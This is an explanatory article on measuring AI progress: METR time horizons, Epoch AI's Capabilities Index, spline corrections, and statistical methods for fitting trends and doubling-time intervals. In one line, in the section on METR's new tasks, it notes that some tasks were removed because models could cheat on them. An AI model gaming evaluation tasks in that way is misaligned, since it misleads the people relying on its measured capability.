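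Even on the Standard harness alone, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort, a bigger difference than that between Claude Opus 5 and Astra. A series of best scores therefore mixes the effects of better models and more generous settings.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Earlier work had reported "emergent" abilities, meaning tasks on which small language models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from a similar choice of metric, because the metrics gave credit only when the whole answer was correct.

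Suppose an answer has ten independent parts, and the chance of getting each part right rises steadily as models grow, from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The chance of getting all ten right is then 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. Progress looks steady if the scoring gives partial credit, but under all-or-nothing scoring the ability seems absent for several model sizes before it appears.

The jump is still real for someone who needs the whole answer, because a long multiplication with one wrong digit is wrong. But it is not evidence that anything changed abruptly inside the models.

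### Using task length as the scale

Log-odds remove the ceiling at 100%, but they still depend on the questions in one test. METR's time horizon instead measures capability by how long tasks take a skilled person, a quantity that people understand outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

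They first measured how long the tasks take people. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Looking up a simple fact takes about a minute, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another 56 minutes. Greatly speeding up a program for testing stock trades takes 8 hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks without a suitable human time, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

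AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and METR recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. The last step was to fit a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log2 h − log2 t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%. The log-odds form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of task length, and the chance of success forms an S-shaped "logistic" curve.

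The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, where the odds are 4 to 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Its odds therefore rose fourfold when the length halved twice, which makes β about 0.7. In other words, each doubling of the task's length cut its odds roughly in half. With the horizon rounded to an hour, the curve looks like this:

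| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of a little over half a minute, but this is only an extrapolation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the latest results, does not include 99% horizons. METR explains there that measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

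Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same pace. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate. If newer models had flatter curves, the 80% horizon would grow more slowly than the 50% horizon.

Unlike a test score, which stops at 100%, h has no maximum, because a task can always be longer. In practice, the available tasks limit how high h can be measured. The longest in METR's collection take people about 30 hours, and when a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, only a few long ones determine where its curve crosses 50%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

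### What an hour on this scale means

The horizon is measured in hours of human work, so an AI agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

The human hours also measure how long a task takes someone new to the job. Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of real programming problems from METR's own projects to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer about 27 to 96 minutes. If this ratio were the same for all tasks, using maintainers' times would divide every horizon by the same number and leave the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would change if the ratio increases with the length of the task.

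A model's 50% horizon reflects the difficulty of an average task of that length, so its chance of success on an individual task can be much higher or lower than 50%. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A long task, as METR defines it, is one that people can't easily divide among themselves, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so doing more short tasks doesn't lengthen the horizon.

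The scale also applies mainly to self-contained tasks with a clear test of success, like those in METR's collection. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or the need to coordinate in real time. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. None of the tasks scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks. This is some evidence that the growth rate applies more widely than the horizon lengths themselves, but it doesn't settle whether the rate holds for work messier than anything in the collection.

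Even on METR's own kinds of tasks, a model whose horizon is twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable. If capability were proportional to the horizon, every doubling would be as large an advance as all earlier progress combined. The rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes to GPT-5's 137 minutes, which took less than six months, would then exceed all progress from the first computers to February 2025, and few people would say it did.

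### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index grew out of a different problem, benchmark saturation. Epoch AI notes that within one to three years, the best models tend to all score near the maximum on a benchmark, so it can no longer separate them. No single benchmark covers the whole range from early models to current ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, therefore sets out a method for placing many models and benchmarks on one numerical scale.

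The method resembles item-response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. A student's mark depends on the student's ability and the difficulty of the exam. If enough students take more than one exam, researchers can estimate both from the marks.

For example, suppose model A scores 20% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 80%. On a hard benchmark, B scores 20% and model C scores 80%. A and C have no test in common, but they can be compared through B, which took both. Going from 20% to 80% is a gain of 2.8 log-odds, so if the two benchmarks are equally sensitive to ability, C is 2.8 above B and 5.5 above A (calculated before rounding).

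Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the full formula, which in log-odds is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α × (C − D)

where s is the expected score, C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope matters because some benchmarks react more strongly than others to a given gain in capability. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, from the same series as ARC-AGI-3, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21.

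| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |
| Gain in log-odds for each ECI point | 0.08 | 0.21 |

A ten-point ECI gain adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. On any given benchmark, each ECI point adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, whatever the starting score. The ECI is therefore a kind of log-odds scale shared by many benchmarks, though the log-odds added per point differ between them. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, the expected odds of success rise about threefold a year on WeirdML and nineteenfold on ARC-AGI.

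Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, without using release dates or training compute, so nothing in the formula forces the index to grow steadily over time. To keep the results stable, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 10% and 90%, where the tests separate models best.

### Why the index has no doubling time

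The formula contains only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores the same. So would multiplying them all by ten and dividing the slopes by ten. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which it did by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. One ECI point is, by definition, a twentieth of the difference in capability between these two models.

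A doubling time for the ECI depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. At 14 points a year, an index of 150 would take 10.7 years to reach 300. If Epoch AI had set the two models to 30 and 50 instead, GPT-5's index would double from 50 to 100 in 3.6 years, even though the models and their scores would be the same.

Differences between scores do not depend on the scale's zero, and ratios of those differences do not depend on its unit either. The frontier's growth of 14 points a year is about 2.3 times the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, and that ratio would be the same with a different zero or unit. Epoch AI therefore treats the absolute slope as meaningless, but treats a change in slope, such as the one it dates to April 2024, as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

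This interpretation requires that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI intends a gain from 100 to 110 to be as impressive, in theory, as one from 140 to 150. But the equal spacing comes from the logistic curve, which the method assumes for every benchmark. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and stretch some parts of the scale relative to others. A moderately different curve would probably still show the large changes in slope, but it might not show the small ones.

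Developers can optimize their models for particular tests, so Epoch AI's index may overestimate some models' capability. And because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, a model's score can change without new data on that model. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in one of Epoch AI's datasets and 153.1 in another. The difference is well within the uncertainty, but a trend should use values from a single dataset.

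### A straight line and an exponential for the same progress

The ECI's frontier rises in a straight line, while METR's time horizon rises exponentially. On ordinary axes, the first chart suggests steady improvement and the second an explosion. The two formulas explain why both charts can describe the same progress:

- time horizon: log-odds = β × (log2 h − log2 t)
- ECI: log-odds = α × (C − D)

METR measures a task's difficulty by its length, which enters the formula as a logarithm. The ECI's C therefore corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon h. If C rises by the same amount every year, log2 h should too, which means h is multiplied by the same factor every year. When Epoch AI compares trends, it takes the logarithm of METR's horizons to put them on a roughly linear scale.

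Three models show the connection. GPT-4's horizon comes from METR's newer task set and the other two come from the older one, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 minutes |

The second step is larger in minutes (78 versus 55), but the first is larger in doublings of the horizon (3.9 versus 1.2). The first step is also larger on the ECI, which rises by 15.6 points and then by 8.2. Over the two steps together, one doubling corresponds to 4.7 ECI points.

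That is close to the roughly 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI reported when it launched the index. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or growth of about 7× a year, which nearly matches METR's 6.9× for models released since 2023. The match is partly luck, because METR's faster estimate for models released since 2024 implies only about 3.4 points per doubling. Between the models in the table, the rate varies from 4.0 to 6.7, so although the two scales are related, one can't convert precisely between them.

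So the data cannot settle whether AI capability grows linearly or exponentially, because the answer depends on whether one plots a quantity or its logarithm. Plotting 2^(ECI/5) instead of the ECI, for example, would give an exponential that doubles every 4.3 months. But 2^(ECI/10) is an equally valid transformation, and it would double every 8.6 months. Only a link to something outside the index, such as how long tasks take humans, gives a reason to prefer one transformation to the other.

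### When task length and difficulty come apart

The time horizon's link to human time depends on the assumption that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to let the data determine how difficulty rises with length. They required only that longer tasks never be easier on average. All 26 systems shared one curve, whereas METR had earlier tried a separate curve for each system and found no improvement.

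The result is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour were, on average, barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same size on a semi-log chart.

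Suppose, using invented numbers, that doubling the task length normally adds one unit of difficulty but adds only 0.2 units in the flat stretch. A tenfold increase in task length is 3.3 doublings, so it requires 3.3 units of improvement in the normal range and 0.7 in the flat stretch. A model that improves by one unit every four months would take 13 months to make that increase in the normal range and under three months in the flat stretch. Its horizon would grow quickly through the flat stretch and then slow down, even though its ability grew steadily.

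Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from curves fitted to the other four. Both versions of their method predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. For most of the 26 individual systems, however, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the evidence comes mainly from pooling them.

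One of the two versions also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and accounts for the dependence between repeated attempts by the same system. When a system tried a task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Running a model many more times on the same tasks therefore adds less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

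The correction matters most for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the spline give almost the same curve, so the correction barely changes recent horizons. However, the finding makes growth rates measured from the GPT-4 period harder to interpret, because some of the growth in minutes came from crossing the flat stretch.

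Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes. Rescaled with two constants, these abilities almost matched METR's published horizons for frontier systems, with an R² of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale (1 would be a perfect fit). They matched visibly more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. A high R² is easier to reach when the data span several orders of magnitude, as these do, but this doesn't affect the comparison with the corrected horizons.

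Their explanation is that a system's ability estimate depends on its results across all the tasks, while the flat stretch affects only some of them. The straight line is therefore accurate enough to measure ability, even where it converts ability into the wrong number of minutes. On this view, METR's published series may be better as a capability index like the ECI than as a measure of task length. Equal vertical steps on METR's semi-log chart would be equal gains in ability, so a straight line would mean steady progress on METR's tasks. The corrected horizon is the better estimate of how long a task GPT-4 could complete half the time.

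Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, since neither they nor METR use release dates to estimate the horizons. They question what will happen when researchers add longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising with the logarithm of human time beyond the 30 hours or so that the current tasks cover. If difficulty levels off again beyond that point, a small gain in ability could move the measured horizon from days to weeks. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon could stall while models keep improving.

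## Fitting the trend and stating its uncertainty

Measuring a rate of progress means fitting a trend to dated values on a suitable scale. The result depends on the fitting method, which products or models are included, and the year the series begins. For METR's time horizons, changing the starting year alone changes the doubling time from 196 days to 89.

### Three ways to fit a trend

The quickest method uses only the first and last values, as in the comparison of the P100 with the Blackwell Ultra. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper. The base-2 logarithm of 6 is 2.58, so horizons doubled 2.58 times in nine months, or once every 3.5 months. An error in either endpoint directly changes the calculated rate, because the method ignores the values in between.

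A log-linear fit uses every value:

1. Take the logarithm of each value, y = log x.
2. Find the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points as small as possible ("least squares").
3. Read the rate from the slope of the line.

The slope has an exact formula, where a bar marks an average:

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

One can also fit the exponential curve without taking logarithms, by having a computer search for the starting value a and annual factor g that minimize the sum of (x − a·g^t)².

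All three methods agree if the data are perfect, but they respond very differently to errors. A toy series that doubles every year illustrates this. Each row after the first contains one twofold error.

| Five yearly values | Error | End points | Log-linear fit | Original-scale fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | None | 2.00× | 2.00× | 2.00× |
| 20, 20, 40, 80, 160 | First value twice too high | 1.68× | 1.74× | 1.95× |
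| 10, 20, 80, 80, 160 | Middle value twice too high | 2.00× | 2.00× | 1.72× |
| 10, 20, 40, 80, 80 | Last value half what it should be | 1.68× | 1.74× | 1.49× |

For five yearly values, the log-linear slope is a weighted sum of the logarithms, with weights of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. In the second row, the base-2 logarithms are 4.32, 4.32, 5.32, 6.32 and 7.32, so the slope is 0.8 doublings a year, or a factor of 2^0.8 = 1.74 a year. Because the weights are symmetrical, a twofold error in the first value changes the slope by as much as a twofold error in the last. An error in the middle value moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope.

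The original-scale fit hardly reacts to an error in the first value but reacts strongly to one in the last, because it counts errors in absolute units. Suppose a curve misses a horizon of 4 minutes by a factor of two and a horizon of 200 minutes by 10%:

| | Twofold miss at 4 minutes | 10% miss at 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Error in minutes | 4 | 20 |
| Squared | 16 | 400 |
| Error in natural logarithm | 0.693 | 0.095 |
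| Squared | 0.480 | 0.009 |

The 10% miss counts 25 times as much as the twofold miss on the original scale, whereas the twofold miss counts about 53 times as much on the logarithmic scale. Fitting a steep exponential trend on the original scale therefore produces a curve that mostly describes the last few values.

Whether to fit a straight line to the logarithms or an exponential curve to the original values depends on how the errors vary in size. If they are roughly the same percentage at every level, as errors in prices and estimates of computing power usually are, the straight-line fit gives each date appropriate weight. If they are the same absolute size throughout, it is better to fit the original values, because taking logarithms would exaggerate the noise in the smallest ones. Zero also has no logarithm, so the straight-line fit can't include values of zero.

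A log-linear fit also usually gives a more precise rate than a calculation from the two end points. With 21 yearly values and independent errors of equal size, the rate calculated from the end points has about twice the standard error of the fitted slope. With five values, the two are almost equally precise.

### The median and the mean

Converting a line fitted to logarithms back into the original units gives an estimate of the median, not the mean. Suppose a price is equally likely to be $50 or $200. The average of the two logarithms corresponds to $100, but the average price is $125.

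If the errors in the natural logarithm follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. The mean is therefore 13% higher than the median when σ is 0.5 and 65% higher when σ is 1. If σ is the same at every date, this ratio is constant, so the mean and the median grow at the same rate.

The difference between the median and the mean matters more for forecasts, where uncertainty grows with the time horizon. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) forecasts the median cost, which doesn't require estimating the variance. The median is what someone needs to judge whether a price is more likely than not to fall below a threshold, but budgeting for many such purchases requires the mean, which will be higher.

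### All models or only the record-setters

The choice of data points can change the slope as much as the choice of method. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the computation used to train 123 notable machine-learning systems. They fitted log-linear trends and calculated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means drawing a new dataset of the same size from the original, with some systems appearing several times and others not at all, and refitting the trend. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the range of the middle 95% of results. Because they expected their estimates of training compute to be right only within a factor of about two, they also multiplied each value by a random number between ½ and 2.

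"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 5.7 months afterwards. The estimated doubling time for 2016 to 2022 depended on which systems were included.

| Systems, 2016–2022 | Number | OOMs a year | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 0.54 | 6.7 months | 4.9–10.0 |
| Regular-scale | 60 | 0.61 | 5.9 months | 4.4–7.9 |
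| Large-scale | 19 | 0.34 | 10.7 months | 7.9–25.6 |
| Record-setters | 7 | 0.42 | 8.5 months | 2.3–19.3 |
| Record-setters, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 9 | 0.48 | 7.5 months | |

"Large-scale" systems are those that used far more compute than others of their time. Sevilla and colleagues picked them out by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that gave the same selection. They acknowledged that other interpretations were possible. Moving the threshold to include 32 large systems changed the two doubling times only slightly, to 6.7 months for the regular systems and 11.6 months for the large ones.

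The last two rows show how much a few outliers can change a trend fitted to record-setters. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, used so much compute that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much. Until a system beats such an extreme record, ordinary growth adds no new points. Removing the two AlphaGo systems therefore *increases* the number of record-setters from seven to nine and makes the trend steeper. (Sevilla and colleagues' text gives a one-year doubling time for the trend with the AlphaGo systems, but their table gives 8.5 months.) Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setters because outliers are likely to dominate.

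The same few systems help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012–2018, using 15 systems, while Lyzhov found one of more than two years for 2018–2020. The AlphaGo family is near the top of the trend at the end of the first period and the start of the second. Sevilla and colleagues favor the explanation that the earlier studies mixed two separate trends, though they note that there may instead have been a single trend that slowed after 2017.

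A lucky test result can set a record, just as one wrong price can set the minimum in a series of the cheapest hardware, so a frontier tends to lie too high. If this bias is the same at every date, it doesn't affect the slope. But if researchers test more models each year, there are more chances for a lucky result, and the frontier can rise faster than the underlying ability.

A biased selection of systems distorts the measured rate only if the bias changes over time. Sevilla and colleagues expected that adding little-known, low-budget systems equally across all years would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones, so a larger dataset would probably add mostly recent small systems and lengthen the estimated doubling time for the years before 2010.

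Even so, the frontier is the right series for predicting when any system will first reach a milestone. The average of all models better describes the field, though the two may give similar results over a long series. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the 80% horizons of all 32 models in METR's older data and found a doubling time of 6.8 months, close to the roughly seven months METR reports for the frontier.

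### Choosing the starting year

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods, using both its old and new task sets. The last column shows how long a 12-hour horizon, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, would take to grow to 167 hours, a working month, at each doubling time from the new set.

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks | From 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
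| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 2.0 years |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 1.4 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 0.9 years |

To grow from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours, the horizon must increase 13.9-fold, which takes log₂(13.9) = 3.8 doublings. Multiplying 3.8 by the doubling time gives the wait. Counting from February 2026, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, the horizon would reach a working month in early 2028, mid-2027 or January 2027, depending on the doubling time.

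A longer period contains more data, so random errors matter less, but it may include years when the rate was different. A shorter period is more relevant if the rate has changed, but its slope depends on a few models. Someone who has seen the chart can also choose the starting year to get the answer they want, such as the year after which the trend looks steepest. It is therefore best to report the slope for several periods, as METR did, or to choose one period for a reason that doesn't depend on the slope.

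METR gave an uncertainty interval for only one of the three doubling-time estimates that use the new tasks. That interval runs from 107 to 161 days, so the time horizon would reach a working month in 1.1 to 1.7 years. This range includes the uncertainty of the slope within one period but not the effect of choosing a different period, which gives waits from 0.9 to 2.0 years.

The starting horizon is also uncertain. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so a measured 12 hours could be anywhere from 6 to 24. At one doubling every 131 days, the wait would be 1.7 years starting from 6 hours and 1.0 years starting from 24.

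Testing new models won't quickly show which of the three rates is right, because all three trend lines, starting from a time horizon of 12 hours, pass METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements within three months.

The trend is hard to judge over short periods for a related reason. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's data had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which frontier models' horizons fell during 2025. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the trend is visible over several years but argues that noise hides it over shorter periods. Its example is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) was clearly more capable than GPT-4 (March 2023), yet their intervals overlap substantially.

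Overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that two models are indistinguishable, because METR tests both models on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, both measured horizons will be too long, and much of the error cancels when the two are compared. The cancellation is weaker for models of very different ability, because different tasks determine where each one's success curve crosses 50%.

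### New tasks and a corrected mistake

METR's change of tasks affected the slope, even though it was not meant to change what was being measured. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty, or models could cheat on them. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people successfully completing only 5 of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates.

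| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of these changes are well within the old intervals, which were very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes with the old tasks and narrowed to 170 to 729 minutes with the new ones. Together, though, the changes made the trend steeper. Between the oldest and newest models in the table, horizons doubled 5.7 times with the old tasks and 6.5 times with the new ones.

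METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend. It switched its testing software at the same time, but found that the switch had a relatively small effect.

The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them on the new tasks. Those three models are at the early end of the series, where points most influence the fitted slope.

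Two months later METR corrected a mistake that also affected the slope. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR's program for fitting each model's success curve had penalized steep curves, a technique called regularization, which made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, whose 50% crossing depends on only a few long tasks, a shallower curve tends to cross at a longer task length. The mistake therefore exaggerated the horizons of strong models and understated those of weak ones, which made progress look too fast.

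The correction reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest of METR's three rates. Lowering only Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon by 20% would reduce the growth rate between GPT-4 and that model by about 5%. METR's January table predates the correction, so all its estimates that include recent models are probably slightly too fast.

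METR also tested how other choices affect the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model on its chart at the time. The last column of the table converts each change in the horizon into days of progress, assuming the horizon doubles every 131 days.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Difference in days of progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 12.0 hours | |
| Counting all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours | 54 |
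| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 85 |
| Using only private tasks | 7.2 hours | 97 |
| Using only private tasks and adjusting for errors | 5.3 hours | 153 |

The first change improves the model's record but lowers its horizon by a quarter. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed at very easy tasks. METR's curve can only fit these failures by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% crossing towards longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

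The adjustment for errors in task lengths is less certain. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and that 80% of the estimated lengths were within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are therefore probably overestimated. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated to zero noise. It could not rule out a reduction in the horizon of between 0% and 60%.

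Most of these alternatives lower recent horizons more than earlier ones, so they would flatten the trend slightly. The resulting estimates generally stay within the published intervals. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

### Why intervals on doubling times are lopsided

A doubling time is the reciprocal of a slope in doublings a year, which is why converting the growth rate of raw GPU performance stretched the slow side of its interval. The same Epoch AI study estimated that 16-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.30 years, with a 95% interval from 1.69 to 3.62. In doublings a year, this result is almost perfectly symmetrical:

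| | Fast end | Central estimate | Slow end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 1.69 years | 2.30 years | 3.62 years |
| Doublings a year | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Difference from centre, in doublings a year | +0.16 | | −0.16 |

If the slope is b ± s, the doubling time runs from 1/(b + s) to 1/(b − s). This interval extends further above the central estimate of 1/b than below it, by a factor of (b + s)/(b − s). That factor is close to 1 for a precise estimate and becomes very large as s approaches b.

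O'Neill and colleagues estimated that the training compute of 47 frontier models doubled every 5.3 months, with an interval from 5.1 to 5.5. For private investment in AI robotics, with only seven yearly values, they estimated a doubling time of 9.5 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 21.9. Writing the second result as "9.5 months, plus or minus 8" would give a range of 1.5 to 17.5 months, which is too low at both ends. It is better to calculate the interval for the slope and then convert each end to a doubling time.

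### When the interval for the slope includes zero

If the interval for the slope reaches zero, the doubling time has no upper limit. If it extends below zero, the interval for the doubling time also includes halving times. As the slope falls from slightly positive to slightly negative, the doubling time rises to infinity and then jumps to minus infinity, so its interval no longer has ordinary lower and upper ends.

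Sevilla and colleagues ran into this problem with game-playing systems. They had only 13, and training compute varied widely between games. They estimated a slope of 0.8 OOMs a year, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.1, and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an interval from −4.1 to 35.5 months. The doubling-time interval includes one day, which would require a much steeper slope than the data support, but excludes ten years, which is consistent with a slope near zero. The negative end comes from bootstrap samples in which training compute fell over time.

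The slope's interval is easier to interpret. Training compute for games may not have grown at all, or it may have grown by as much as 1.1 OOMs a year. That puts the doubling time at 3.3 months or longer, with no upper limit.

O'Neill and colleagues kept only fits with a positive doubling time, a positive interval, an R² of at least 0.5, and an interval narrower than twice the doubling time. This left 158 of their 298 fits, and they presented 12 of those. The filter is reasonable for choosing series with a usable doubling time, but you can't use the remaining fits to judge how common exponential growth is in AI, because the filter removes series that are flat, falling or erratic.

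The limit on width also excludes some series that are clearly growing. If the slope's interval is symmetrical, its margin must be less than about 62% of the slope. A series with a slope of 1.0 ± 0.7 doublings a year would fail, even though its whole interval is above zero.

### Why forecast errors grow with distance

A tight fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast. A log-linear fit treats each deviation from the trend line as temporary, so a bad year has no effect on the next. In practice, a factory that falls behind schedule may stay behind, and a new manufacturing method may lower costs permanently. Farmer and Lafond therefore model the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

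y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (the "drift"), and n is a random shock. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so shocks accumulate and the cost does not tend to return to a trend line.

This model also changes how to estimate the rate. The average of the yearly changes in y is

(y_last − y_first) / m

where m is the number of yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel, leaving only the two end points. So the end-point method, which wastes information if errors are temporary, is the natural choice if they are permanent. A forecast under this model starts from the latest value instead of the fitted line. Farmer and Lafond found that this improved accuracy on average, especially for short forecasts, because the latest value is often some distance from the line.

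If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the typical forecast error τ years ahead is approximately

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which would accumulate even if one knew the drift exactly. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift, which is repeated in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far into the future as the data extend into the past. Beyond that distance, uncertainty about the rate dominates. (For short series, estimating K adds some further error.)

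Two technologies from Farmer and Lafond's data illustrate the formula over ten years.

| | Transistors | Solar modules |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly change in log cost, μ | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Typical yearly shock, K | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Yearly changes in the data, m | 37 | 33 |
| Median forecast after ten years | 148-fold fall | 2.7-fold fall |
| Typical error in cost | Factor of 2.4 | Factor of 1.7 |
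| Typical error in years of progress | 1.7 years | 5.4 years |

Although the transistor forecast has the larger error in cost, its error in time is smaller because transistor costs fall so much faster. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies generally have larger shocks.

The transistor data also show why a fit can look tight on a semi-log chart. Costs fell by about 8 orders of magnitude over the 37 years. Yearly shocks of 0.24 in the natural logarithm of cost typically accumulate to 1.46 over that period. This is only 8% of the total fall in the logarithm, so it is hard to see on the chart, but it is a factor of about 4.3 in dollars.

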